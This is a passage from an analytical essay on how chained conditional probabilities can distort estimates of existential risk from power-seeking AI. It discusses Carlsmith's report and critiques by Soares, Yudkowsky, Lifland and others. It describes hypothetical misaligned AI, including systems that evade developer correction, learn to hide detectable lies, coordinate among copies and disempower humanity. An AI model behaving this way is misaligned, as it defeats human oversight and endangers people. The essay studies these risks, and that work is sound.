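The experiment is weaker evidence than that calculation makes it look. Each group had only twenty students, and the learners had a further advantage because they had already seen four real results by the fifth question. In two earlier experiments with decks of cards, students who supposed one feature of a card were again less accurate than students who saw it. But the two groups' average estimates were almost the same, and in one experiment the supposers' estimates were *further* from 50% than the learners'. All three experiments suggest that supposing makes conditional judgments worse. Only the election questions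 suggest that people revise too little, but they are closer to forecasts about AI because they concern events that happen once.

Some forecasters worry about the opposite error. In the thread under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Gregory Lewis wrote that better forecasters commonly use conditional chains. He guessed that the chains work in geopolitics because people react too strongly to suggestive early events, such as an altercation that might lead to war, and asking how likely each further step is brings their estimates back down. Lewis was drawing on experience, and the longest chain he could remember using had four steps. His observation is compatible with Yudkowsky's, because people may overreact to real events and underreact to hypothetical ones, and all six of Carlsmith's steps were hypothetical when he wrote his report.

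### Soares's underlying force

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that if one or two surprising stages have already occurred, some underlying force probably makes all the stages likely, so the probabilities of the later stages should rise sharply. He thinks Silver's forecast about Trump failed because it left out this increase.

Soares also argues that if the first two stages on someone's list come true, that person probably understood something important, because the future often goes in directions that nobody named in advance. General doubt about the whole model should then count for less when estimating the later stages. He concludes that proper conditional probabilities become so extreme that nobody could lower the total by splitting the claim into more stages.

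The alignment example nearly supports his claim. A fourth sub-step of the same kind would lower the correct product slightly, from 35% to 33%, because it is a real extra requirement with a 5% chance of failing even if alignment is hard. A forecaster who multiplied the stand-alone figures would halve the product, from 12.5% to 6%.

Carlsmith replied that a good argument should name whatever connects its premises and make that a premise too. If Trump's chances depended mainly on his skill as a campaigner, a forecaster should estimate how likely he was to have that skill, while leaving some room for his winning without it. In the alignment example, the forecaster starts with the 40% chance that alignment is hard. The probability that all three sub-steps happen is 86% if it is hard and 0.8% if it is easy, which gives 35% overall, as before. The forecaster no longer has to revise anything between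 sub-steps, because the sub-steps are independent once we assume either that alignment is hard or that it is easy.

This is a good answer for anyone who can identify the cause. But it makes the division look rather pointless in this case, because the final 35% is only a little below the forecaster's initial 40%, and the three sub-steps mostly measure the same fact.

Carlsmith was less convinced that a common cause connects his premises. The difficulty of alignment seemed to him largely unrelated to when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds to the problem. These look like separate facts, but they can affect the outcome together, since an early arrival leaves less time to solve alignment, however hard it is. When Carlsmith asked how Soares's numbers would change if advanced AI came only after 2070, Soares said he would give humanity much better odds.

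Carlsmith partly agreed with Soares about one pair of premises. Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. Carlsmith said he had been considering changing his 40% for Disempowerment to reflect a closer connection between damage on that scale and a complete loss of human control. He did not give a new figure, but raising the 40% to 60% would raise his overall estimate from 5.1% to 7.7%.

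### Whose picture of the world is right

Carlsmith thought the remaining correlation was mostly about knowledge. His best candidate for a link between alignment, timelines and society's response was that "Eliezer is right about stuff". Evidence that Yudkowsky was right about alignment would be a reason to take him more seriously about how governments will behave, even if the difficulty of alignment does not affect their behavior.

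A connection of this kind matters as much as a physical one when we multiply, because the probabilities describe what a forecaster should believe, and one discovery can change several beliefs at once. Carlsmith's range of estimates illustrates how large the effect could be. Spread evenly over the six premises, his low-end total of 0.1% means 32% for each, and his high-end total of 40% means 86%. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the high figures are right for every premise and an 80% chance that the low figures are. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 8%. If the forecaster instead averages the two figures for each premise before multiplying, each premise gets 43%, and the product is only 0.6%.

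That is an extreme case, because a person can be right about alignment and wrong about politics. Carlsmith sampled from ranges of probabilities for the premises, which narrowed his spread of results somewhat, but he noted that this method misses some kinds of correlation.

He also offered Soares an argument with only two steps. The first is that human-level AI arrives by 2070, and the second is that Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think catastrophe is very likely if it does, are right. But to estimate the probability of the second step, a reader has to either decide how far to trust that group or go back through the arguments about AI that the longer version set out one at a time.

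The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a different kind of common cause in the same forum thread as Lewis. He wrote that when forecasters give a chain of successes too low a probability, the reason is often that people are competently trying to reach the outcome. Most of the uncertainty is then about how hard and how effectively they are trying, which affects every step, so he advised forecasters to reason directly about that shared cause. This describes Trump's campaign well, since one candidate was working towards the nomination at all six stages. It fits the misalignment premise less well, because the developers are trying to prevent B and C. Christiano thought the argument for catastrophe did require several separate things, including that people build such a system despite an obvious incentive to avoid being disempowered by it. He allowed that some other argument might explain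 several of the steps at once.

### Links within the misalignment premise

Sub-steps A, B and C probably depend on one another more strongly than Carlsmith's six premises do. This is an inference from what the steps describe, not a measurement.

Carlsmith writes that whether a system is safe in practice depends on how its capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact. Each of these affects more than one sub-step. If developers cannot see what objectives their training has produced, they are more likely to produce bad ones (B) and less likely to notice (C). A system that can plan well across many contexts (A) can also better predict which behaviour its developers would detect, and so avoid correction (C). Competition with other companies leaves less time for both careful training and testing.

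Carlsmith's premises have more varied subjects. Possibility is about technical progress, Incentives is largely about which kinds of AI are useful, and Disempowerment is about how well people can contain systems that are already causing great damage. Some of these are connected too, as the exchange about Disempowerment showed, but no single fact seems to affect all of them the way the difficulty of understanding AI systems affects both B and C.

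A blatant version of B, however, makes C less likely, because developers will probably notice if a system's goals are very obviously different from what they wanted. Carlsmith expects early, visible failures to give people evidence of the problem and time to work on it, but he doubts that this would be enough. For example, developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it only to avoid the lies they would detect, which would hide the failure without removing its cause.

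The shared causes seem stronger than these opposing links, though someone who expects misalignment to be easy to see could reasonably disagree. If they are stronger, a forecaster who splits the misalignment premise must revise their probabilities more between steps than Carlsmith had to between his premises, and revising them badly will cause a larger error in the final estimate.

### What conditioning requires

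Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is false. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a real problem, which is either treating optional steps as required or conditioning badly and so giving underconfident numbers. He complains that people on LessWrong have too often cited the fallacy by name without looking for the actual mistake. To judge the last of four steps, he says, you have to imagine a world where the first three have come true and you may have learned something important from that.

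Kaufman's cryonics estimate shows how demanding this is. He stated in a footnote that each of his probabilities assumed everything earlier had gone right, and he tried to estimate them that way. For instance, he thought a simulation of his brain was unlikely to be too expensive to run, because a world that had reached that stage would very probably have cheap and powerful computers. He still found it "really hard" to take in the earlier steps as though he had seen them happen. He called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously, but he defended the method.

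A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that Kaufman might have missed how success at the early steps would change the later probabilities. On Kaufman's figures, freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well, so if they did, there should be some explanation beyond luck. For example, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry, which would reduce nine of the ten later risks. The commenter doubted that anyone could search for such explanations across about thirty separate probabilities.

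Kaufman's adjustment for cheap computers followed from what the earlier steps involved. The commenter's adjustment comes from asking *why* the earlier steps succeeded, which is easier to forget. Part of the reason may be that there are two ways to suppose something, which Eva, Shear and Fitelson call indicative and subjunctive in *Four Approaches to Supposition*. In the indicative kind, we consider what to believe if it turns out that a system has acquired goals across contexts, while in the subjunctive kind, we consider what would happen if a system were to acquire them, and are inclined to keep the rest of the world as we already picture it. The chain rule needs the indicative kind. In the alignment example, a forecaster who adds A but otherwise keeps the world as first imagined will leave the probability that alignment is hard at 40%. B and C then both stay at 50%, and the result is 12.5%.

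So before each estimate, a forecaster should ask what most probably explains the success of the earlier steps, revise the probability of that explanation, and only then judge the next step. For sub-step C, the forecaster should ask how the developers came to build a system with the wrong goals. They may have been careless, in which case they will probably test it carelessly too. They may have been careful but defeated by a hard problem, which also makes them less likely to catch the fault. Or they may have made an isolated slip that a routine check would catch. Byrnes similarly argues that a team that has fixed three problems only after they appeared is less likely to prevent the fourth, whereas a team that has repeatedly prevented small problems deserves slightly more confidence that it will prevent large ones.

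The forecaster can also check the estimates by working in reverse order, estimating C first, then B given C, and finally A given both. A correct product is the same in any order, so if the two products differ, at least one of the estimates has left something out.

These methods can correct the conditional probabilities, but they leave out any catastrophe that happens when one of the listed steps is false. If a system seeks power during a single long task and has no aims beyond it, sub-step A is false. This case therefore falls within the 50% that the first factor excludes, and revising the estimates for B or C cannot add it back.

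## Routes to catastrophe that a single chain leaves out

A forecaster can account for that catastrophe only by estimating its probability separately and adding it to the product. For any outcome that is certain once all the listed steps have happened, the full probability is:

P(outcome) = P(every step happens) + P(the outcome happens although a step is false)

Multiplying the steps gives only the first term, which was 35% in the alignment example. Sub-step A has a 50% chance of being false. If a system without goals that carry across contexts still has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and no other routes are omitted, the second term is 50% × 10%, or 5 percentage points, and the full probability is 40%.

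Five percentage points matter far more to a low estimate than to a high one. Adding them would double Carlsmith's 5% but raise Soares's 77% only to 82%.

### Where the six premises can fail

Carlsmith's figures imply a 95% chance that at least one of his premises is false. The table sorts these cases by the first premise to fail, so no possible future appears twice. The last column shows how likely catastrophe would have to be in each case to add one percentage point to the total.

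| First premise to fail | Probability | Chance of catastrophe needed to add one point |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 35% | 2.9% |
| Incentives | 13% | 7.7% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Power Seeking | 7.3% | almost ruled out |
| Disempowerment | 8.1% | almost ruled out |
| Catastrophe | 0.3% | ruled out |
| None | 5.1% | already in the product |

In the forum thread under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith says that basically any catastrophe of the kind he means would satisfy the last three premises. A possible exception is a system that gains power mostly peacefully, such as by selling useful services, and does little visible damage on the way. But a permanent loss of human control would itself do far more than a trillion dollars of harm.

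That leaves the first three rows, which add up to 79%. Carlsmith allows a percentage point or two for omitted routes, which works out to an average chance of catastrophe of 1.3% to 2.5% across those rows. By comparison, he puts the chance at 9.9% once APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them.

### Accidents and easy alignment

When the misalignment premise is the first to fail, people can build APS systems and have strong reasons to do so. The premise compares safe systems with dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy, so it can be false because the dangerous ones do not look attractive. Somebody might still deploy one by accident. For example, developers might recognise that a system is dangerous and decide never to release it, but fail to contain it during testing. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith asked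 Soares which routes accounted for the probability he placed outside the premises. Soares answered that he mostly meant unintended deployment, along with various odd and surprising ways for some clause of the premises to be false.

Catastrophe can also happen when the premise is false because safe systems are not much harder to build. Carlsmith himself suggested to Soares that alignment might be easy "but we mess up anyway". His account of developers makes this plausible, since he expects their caution to vary widely and the least responsible ones to use APS systems despite the risk.

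Suppose that carelessness or accident still has a 20% chance of causing more than a trillion dollars of damage when the misalignment premise is false. Carlsmith's figure when the premise is true is 65%. If his last two probabilities stay the same, these routes add 31.2% × 20% × 40% × 95%, or 2.4 percentage points, and the total becomes 7.5%. To double his estimate, the 20% would have to be 43%, which is two thirds of his 65%. Even then, the 40% for Disempowerment is probably too high when alignment is easy, because people who have suffered a disaster that a simple precaution would have prevented can start taking that precaution.

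How much a forecaster should add also depends on where "much harder" begins, because difficulty comes in degrees but the premise must be either true or false. If safe systems turn out to be moderately harder to build, a strict reader will call the premise false, but developers under competitive pressure may cut corners almost as often as they would if it were true. A stricter threshold therefore lowers the product and increases the danger in the cases the premise excludes.

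The illustrative split into A, B and C leaves out different routes than Carlsmith's premise does. Sub-steps B and C require the system's goals to go wrong and the developers to fail to correct them, either because correction is difficult or because the developers are careless. The product therefore already includes cases where alignment is easy but people bungle it, though it omits the system that seeks power during a single task. A forecaster who replaced Carlsmith's premise with this split but kept his percentage point or two for omitted routes would count some of those routes twice.

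### Weak incentives and systems outside the definition

Carlsmith's appendix allows a rough estimate of the risk from people who build dangerous systems without strong incentives, perhaps out of curiosity. He gives the misalignment premise a 40% probability if there are strong incentives to build APS systems, and 35% when he assumes nothing about incentives. He puts the chance of strong incentives at 80%, so the 35% should equal 0.8 × 40% plus 0.2 times the probability under weak incentives, which must therefore be 15%.

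If the later premises keep their combined probability of about 25%, the route adds 65% × 20% × 15% × 25%, or half a percentage point. The calculation is sensitive to rounding, since the 15% would have been 5% or 25% if Carlsmith had written 33% or 37% instead of 35%. But even the higher figure would add only 0.8 points. The route adds little because Carlsmith thinks that incentives are unlikely to be weak, and that when they are, a dangerous system is less likely to seem worth deploying.

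Systems that narrowly miss the APS definition could matter even if nobody builds an APS system. Soares used a broader concept than Carlsmith's, AI that can carry out chains of reasoning long and deep enough to develop something like lethal nanotechnology, and he warned that this difference might explain part of their disagreement. He also suspected that his standard for "planning" was much easier to meet than Carlsmith's, because he thought any system that can design a device to do a particular job in the real world must be planning in some sense.

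Carlsmith kept the definition narrow because, in his view, a system can seek power as a means to its other goals only if it makes plans and understands what power would do for it. He compares systems without these abilities to squirrels, which evolved to hide nuts for the winter but don't take other steps that might help them survive it. An AI could likewise do sophisticated work in one area without seeking power elsewhere. If he is right, systems that fail the planning or awareness condition should be much less dangerous.

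A system could fail only the capability condition if it could plan and understand power but fell slightly short of the best humans at every important task. It would have the same reason to seek power as an APS system but less ability to get it, although Carlsmith notes that copies of an AI system may coordinate much better than groups of people. He gives a 35% chance that the Possibility premise is false. If such systems had a 3% chance of causing catastrophe in that case, they would add about one percentage point to the total risk.

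Some catastrophes are missing because Carlsmith was not estimating them. He sets aside cases where AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and cases where misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power. One commenter in the *Draft report* thread pointed out that a small group of people who controlled advanced AI could also use nearly all of the ways he lists for an AI system to gain power. Another asked him to estimate the total risk from AI as well, because a narrowly defined risk can look small and give readers a false sense of security. These cases belong in an estimate of all AI risk, but adding them to Carlsmith's 5% would change what he was estimating.

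### At most half of the risk

In reply to Rob's criticism in the same thread, Carlsmith said that Incentives and the misalignment premise were the main premises that could be false even if a catastrophe occurred. He added that he did not see the routes his chain missed as a result as "more than e.g. 50% of the risk". He later told Soares much the same, this time including cases where alignment is easy but people still bungle it.

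If omitted routes make up a share *s* of the total risk, the total is the product divided by 1 − *s*. A share of one half doubles Carlsmith's 5.1% to 10.3%. His own allowance of one or two percentage points implies a share between 16% and 28%, so one half is probably the most he would accept rather than his best guess. He told another commenter that he had yet to hear of routes that could plausibly account for more than two thirds of the risk. At two thirds, the total would be 15%.

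Soares reached 77% using Carlsmith's three-premise version, and he thought that other routes, which that figure leaves out, pushed the true risk higher still. His estimate differs from Carlsmith's 5.1% because the two men disagreed about the premises themselves. For omitted routes alone to raise 5.1% to 77%, they would have to make up 93% of the risk.

Carlsmith sets his limit by judgment, without a calculation, but the table can be used to test it. For the omitted routes to match the product, the average chance of catastrophe across the first three rows would have to be 6.5%. That is about two thirds of his 9.9% for cases where APS systems are feasible and strongly incentivised. Someone who shares his view of the later premises would need a good reason to think the excluded cases are that dangerous. If almost any advanced AI is likely to take over, 6.5% is far too low, but most of the probabilities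 in the chain should then be higher too.

### The argument about the 80%

In August 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* on LessWrong. He argued that people who ask AI companies for modest safety measures have to persuade a well-informed audience, which discourages careless reasoning. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that "moderates" at Open Philanthropy had held views that now looked absurd. One of his examples was Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he attributed to the multiple-stage fallacy and said allowed "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

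Another commenter told Yudkowsky that this was false. The 80% is for *strong incentives* to build *APS systems*, which is a narrower claim than somebody trying to build an AI agent. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter still agreed that Carlsmith's report suffers from the fallacy, and had thought so when it came out. The commenter's reason was that the report omits a route, since AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems.

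The commenter gave the premise a probability of 90%, later revised to perhaps 95%. A third participant offered to bet against the 90%, suggesting that spending of more than $1 billion a year would count as a strong incentive. The commenter had meant a much higher threshold, and incentives at the time APS systems become feasible. By then, other kinds of AI might be more competitive, including ones that do not model the effects of gaining power. This doubt about the premise offers little reassurance if those other systems could also take over.

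The commenter was surprised that Carlsmith says almost nothing in his report about what counts as a strong incentive. He doesn't say how much money or demand is enough. He does explain that there can be incentives to make something with a dangerous feature even if people don't want the feature itself. If people will buy tables, and flammable tables are the most efficient to make, then there are incentives to make flammable tables.

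Raising the 80% for the incentives premise to 95% would increase Carlsmith's product from 5.1% to 6.1%, and raising it to 100% would give 6.4%. The commenter's objection also gives 6.4% if catastrophe is just as likely when incentives are weak, because a forecaster can then leave the premise out. The premise was a poor example for anyone who thinks 5% was absurdly low, because for this route alone to double the estimate, catastrophe would need a 40% chance when incentives are weak, compared with 9.9% when they are strong.

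Other commenters disagreed about how to judge such errors in retrospect. One warned that hindsight makes mistakes look obvious when they were not. Another replied that new evidence can also expose a mistake in reasoning that was there all along, as when a counterexample to a published proof leads mathematicians to the faulty step. We can learn little about the 80% from hindsight, because things with an 80% chance usually happen. Omitting the routes is more like the error in the proof, since a careful reader could have found them in 2021 without new evidence, and Carlsmith had already found several.

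### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

Soares advised forecasters to make more use of disjunctions, or alternative routes. But listing routes can inflate an estimate, just as listing steps can deflate it. If a forecaster gives each of four routes to catastrophe a probability of 20%, the chance that at least one happens is 20% when they always happen together, 59% when they are independent (1 − 0.8⁴), and 80% when no two can happen together.

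The reverse multiple-stage fallacy is to list many routes to an outcome, give each a probability that is slightly too high, and combine them into a misleadingly large total. The cautious estimator who moves every figure a quarter of the way to 50% would commit it. If four independent routes each have a true probability of 5%, the chance that at least one occurs is about 19%. The estimator would give each route about 16% and get a total of about 51%.

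People seldom publish such a calculation. More often they call the case for an outcome "disjunctive" and imply that the outcome must be likely because there are many routes to it. Lewis, who had defended conditional chains in the *Draft report* thread, warned there that several paths that each seem "not-too-improbable" could mislead people in this way.

When events share a common cause, treating them as independent underestimates the chance that all of them happen and overestimates the chance that at least one does. Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, each of four events independently has a 50% chance of happening, and if it is easy, none can happen, so each has a 20% chance overall. If the events are steps that must all happen, the probability of catastrophe is 40% × 0.5⁴, or 2.5%, but treating them as independent overall gives 0.16%. If they are routes,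 any one of which is enough, the probability is 40% × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 37.5%, but treating them as independent overall gives 59%.

The routes around the misalignment premise probably share causes. A developer careless enough to fail to solve an easy alignment problem is also more likely to lose control of a system that nobody meant to deploy. Both failures might happen in the same disaster, and a forecaster who estimates each route separately and adds the results will count that disaster twice.

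To avoid this, the forecaster can estimate each route on the assumption that the earlier ones have not led to catastrophe. In the example, the first route has a probability of 20%. If it does not happen, alignment is less likely to be hard, and the probability of the second route falls to 12.5%. The third then has a probability of 7% and the fourth 4%. The forecaster multiplies the chances of avoiding each route in turn (80%, 87.5%, 93% and 96%) to get a 62.5% chance of survival, which leaves the correct 37.5% for catastrophe. This method also uses a chain of conditional probabilities, but its steps lead to survival.

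## The same question asked as steps to survival

Carlsmith also presents his argument in the appendix as reasons for expecting safety, to counter the bias towards scepticism he suspected in readers. The short version gives three reasons. APS systems may not become feasible before 2070 (35%). If they do, safe ones may not be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (65%). If safe ones are much harder to build, the dangerous ones may still not disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (80%). Any one of these is enough to avoid the catastrophe, so the probability of avoiding it is 35% + 65% × 65% + 65% × 35% × 80%, or about 95%.

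Each number is 100% minus the matching number in the negative version, so the 95% adds no support to the original 5%. Rewording the question can still reveal a habit of doubting every claim. Suppose someone reads the evidence as Carlsmith does but takes ten percentage points off the probability of each claim. This person would write 55%, 25% and 10% in the negative version, which gives a 1.4% chance of catastrophe, but 25%, 55% and 70% in the positive version, which gives a 10% chance of catastrophe.

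In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares objects that the new wording does not correct for estimates that drift towards 50%. Three estimates of 50% give a 12.5% chance of catastrophe in either version, because catastrophe still has to pass every step. Soares feared that Carlsmith's low result came from "his choice of which side gets the conjunctions".

### Three requirements for survival

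Soares offered a chain of steps towards survival instead. He wrote that humanity will be alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture deals with alignment competently. Someone trying to seem suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. None of these figures seems pessimistic, but multiplying them gives only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said the numbers were not his own and were only meant to show what a chain towards survival feels like. He thought forecasters should have to reconcile such a chain with their chain towards catastrophe.

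Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that its result depends mostly on whether survival requires all three things. He thought it clearly did not, because humanity has some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, and a less competent field might still solve a fairly easy problem. He was unsure how to assign a probability to "you need all three", since that seemed to require a probability about his own probabilities.

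A forecaster can avoid that puzzle by estimating the chance of survival in each case separately. Soares's illustration omits one route to survival. He gave a 15% chance that APS systems would not be feasible by 2070, in which case humanity can reach that date without easy alignment or a competent research culture. The table adds this route, assuming that the 75% and 60% do not depend on when AI arrives. The survival chances in the last three rows are invented for the example.

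| Case | Probability | Chance of survival | Contribution to survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No APS systems by 2070 | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| At least 20 years, easy alignment, competent culture | 15.8% | 100% | 15.8% |
| At least 20 years, easy alignment, poor culture | 10.5% | 60% | 6.3% |
| At least 20 years, hard alignment | 8.8% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Less than 20 years | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Survival rises from 22.5% to 49%, and more than half of the 49% comes from routes outside Soares's chain. Omitted routes therefore distort the counter-chain at least as much as they distort Carlsmith's chain. But adding routes is not enough to reach Carlsmith's conclusion. For survival to reach 95%, its average chance in the last three rows would have to be about 93%. Carlsmith is nearly that optimistic about bad cases, since his later figures leave a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe even if his first three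 premises all hold.

He told Soares that this optimism came from many smaller doubts added together. Alignment might be easy, AI might arrive late or improve gradually, society might respond well, and people might correct failures as they occur. Each possibility gave him some reason to doubt premises that Soares considered more than 90% likely.

Soares thought that such routes require more than they appear to. Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI crashing the financial system and killing 50 million people before humanity stopped it, and expected research bans and intense international coordination to follow. Soares agreed that this might change attitudes, but again doubted that an AI would do that much damage and no more. Surviving by learning from a disaster thus takes at least two steps, a disaster of the right size and a good response to it. Soares was pessimistic about the response too, because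 he did not expect even the coronavirus pandemic to make governments stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents.

### Soares's sixteen requirements

In July 2022, Soares published *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which gives a much longer list of what survival needs. Soares (2022) put the probability of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%. The list has sixteen requirements, covering the state of the world, the technical work, and the organisations that build the AI. For example, a leading organisation needs enough time to align its system, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. If survival needs all sixteen, failing at any one of them leads to ruin.

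The list is open to the same objection Soares had made to Carlsmith's. If the requirements were independent, an 80% chance of meeting each would leave a 2.8% chance of survival, and even 90% would leave only 19%. Soares anticipated this and accepted that the requirements are correlated, since a civilisation that solves one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He also called the model rough, since very good technical solutions might make up for a badly run organisation, and humanity might avoid the problem altogether, for instance by learning to emulate human brains first.

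His estimate stays above 90% because of a single judgment, that humanity will probably not become much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. He argued that listing more problems cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that this judgment is wrong. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of becoming that much more competent, and would then have a 98% chance of meeting each of the sixteen requirements, compared with 60% otherwise. The chance of meeting all sixteen is then about 7%. Considered alone, each requirement has a 64% chance of being met, and multiplying those sixteen figures gives less than 0.1%.

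Doubling the list to thirty-two similar requirements would lower the 7% to 5%. Soares's limit is therefore exact only if a competent humanity is certain to solve every problem, but the length of the list matters much less than the 10%. His main evidence for such a low figure is the American government's handling of Covid-19 and how little alignment work he thought addressed the real problems.

A commenter noticed that Soares had not listed the assumption that a rogue AI would defeat humanity. If the AI might lose, people could survive without meeting the sixteen requirements. In the example, a 30% chance that humanity wins the conflict would raise the chance of survival from 7% to 35%.

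### Reaching a state that lasts

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, shared Soares's concern and compared the problem to a board game. Good players think about "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning. For AI, that would be a lasting state with almost no chance of anyone building a misaligned system capable of disempowering humanity. An intermediate position might be one where the major developers have agreed to slow down and use safer AI systems to watch for dangerous ones.

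Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture a particular system, or group of systems, and ask whether it will disempower humanity. Survival depends on *every* developer who could build such a system either refraining or building it safely. Suppose twenty developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding disaster. If their chances are independent, the chance that all twenty avoid it is 36%. If they all rely on one safety method that works for everybody or for nobody, the chance is 95%. A forecaster who pictures one developer and puts the overall risk at 5% is right only in the second case. Lifland added that some premises may therefore deserve the very high probabilities that people hesitate to give.

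Carlsmith's wording allows for many developers, since his fourth premise concerns the total damage from all deployed systems. Lifland used the six premises himself and got 30%, but he objects to how readers are likely to assign probabilities to them.

Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state where nobody deploys such systems, and said his report could have stressed this more. But he thought estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would be too broad a task, because a forecaster would also have to consider people misusing aligned AI, disasters unrelated to AI, and futures that are merely mediocre. Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent catastrophe.

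The two framings also differ because humanity could reach 2070 having neither suffered a catastrophe nor become permanently safe. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give a 10% chance to catastrophe by that date and a 30% chance to lasting safety. Counting every outcome other than lasting safety as catastrophe would raise the estimated risk from 10% to 70%.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, group the ways humanity could survive into four survival stories. Scientific barriers may prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do emerge, their goals may keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the ones that would (oversight). The three philosophers estimate the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have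 failed, then multiply the chances of failure to get the probability that AI destroys humanity.

The table shows the results for several imagined forecasters.

| Forecaster | Scientific barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
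| Fan of a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%. In their preprint, they calculate the resulting risk as between about 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴).

They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Even someone who is 80% confident that AI will never become extremely powerful would need to be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to bring the risk down to 5%. Their figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's because they cover a few thousand years and include destruction through misuse. They also do not count a loss of political control as destruction if people keep a good deal of autonomy in their own lives.

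Although they talk about survival, they calculate the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities that each of four safeguards fails. Four estimates of 50% give a 6.25% chance of catastrophe, so the objection about middling estimates applies here too. It does little harm to their main claim, since a method that makes risk look too small cannot explain why they find *at least* 5%. It is a bigger problem for anyone who takes the moderate optimist's 6.25% as a best estimate.

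Weak conditioning can also lower the product. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the different stories as structurally independent, but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. For instance, a strategic conflict between AI systems and humanity would make both harder. Suppose the alignment fan's 40% for oversight doesn't account for this overlap and should be 20%. The risk then rises from 21.6% to 28.8%.

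Adding an omitted route raises the risk in Carlsmith's chain but lowers it here, where the route is another way to survive. Cappelen and colleagues discuss some odd cases, such as misaligned systems that hold one another in a stable conflict, and treat most of them as special cases of alignment or oversight. They also allow a forecaster to add a category for other survival stories. Giving that category a 20% chance would lower the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%, and a higher chance would take it below their threshold.

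A published commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes Cappelen and colleagues' approach as a reversal of the usual reasoning, because they start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what might save us. They want this to shift the burden of proof onto people who doubt the risk. Shifting the burden doesn't change the correct probability, but it can change the answers people give. A reader who assigns 10% to any specific claim about the future would get a 66% chance of destruction from four survival stories, but only 0.01% from four steps towards catastrophe.

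Their long time frame also makes the alignment and oversight stories harder to satisfy than they sound. Replying to Rory Svarc, who defended the alignment story, Cappelen and colleagues stress that they are considering failures of alignment over thousands of years. If powerful systems exist throughout, alignment or oversight has to keep working. An independent risk of 0.1% each year leaves only a 14% chance of getting through two thousand years. The chance is higher if the safeguards' success depends on the same underlying facts every year, for the same reason that a shared safety method helped Lifland's developers.

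### When the two estimates do not add up

The probabilities of catastrophe and of avoiding it by the same date must add up to 100%. A forecaster can therefore estimate each outcome with a separate chain of steps and check the total. Carlsmith's 5% and 95% add up only because the second estimate reuses the numbers from the first. The check is more useful when the two chains have different steps.

Someone who accepted Carlsmith's figures and also found Soares's illustration reasonable would give catastrophe 5.1% and survival 22.5%, leaving 72% unassigned. At least one of the chains must underestimate the probability of its outcome, either because it omits routes or because some of its numbers are too low. The total does not show which. Scaling both figures up until they add up to 100% would put catastrophe at 18%, but that assumes both chains are too low by the same factor.

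A forecaster can learn more from the test by looking for the cases that cause the gap. The illustrative split of the misalignment premise assigned 70% to A (goals across contexts), 60% to B (misaligned goals) and 50% to C (no correction). Their product is 21%, which leaves 79% for a safe result if the split omits no routes to misalignment. Suppose the same forecaster lists what a safe result requires. The developers must be able to see what goals their training produced (50%), have time to correct them (70%), and make a correction that lasts after deployment (80%). The product of these is 28%, which is 51 percentage points below 79%.

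Some of the gap comes from the 30% of cases where A is false. A system with no goals beyond its current task may be safe even if its developers cannot see inside it, so the chain towards safety should not have required them to. If the three safety requirements are as likely to be met in these cases as in any others, counting all of these cases as safe narrows the gap by 22 percentage points.

The other 29 points concern systems that do have broader goals, and most of them come from B, where the forecaster gave a 40% chance that the goals would be acceptable without correction. The chain towards safety left out that chance by always requiring developers to inspect and correct the goals. Carlsmith gives some probability to the idea that AI systems "just do what you train them to do", in which case that requirement is unnecessary. Soares thinks expecting alignment to be easy is like expecting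 new code to have no bugs. If he is right, the forecaster's 60% for B is too low.

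## What an undivided estimate can hide

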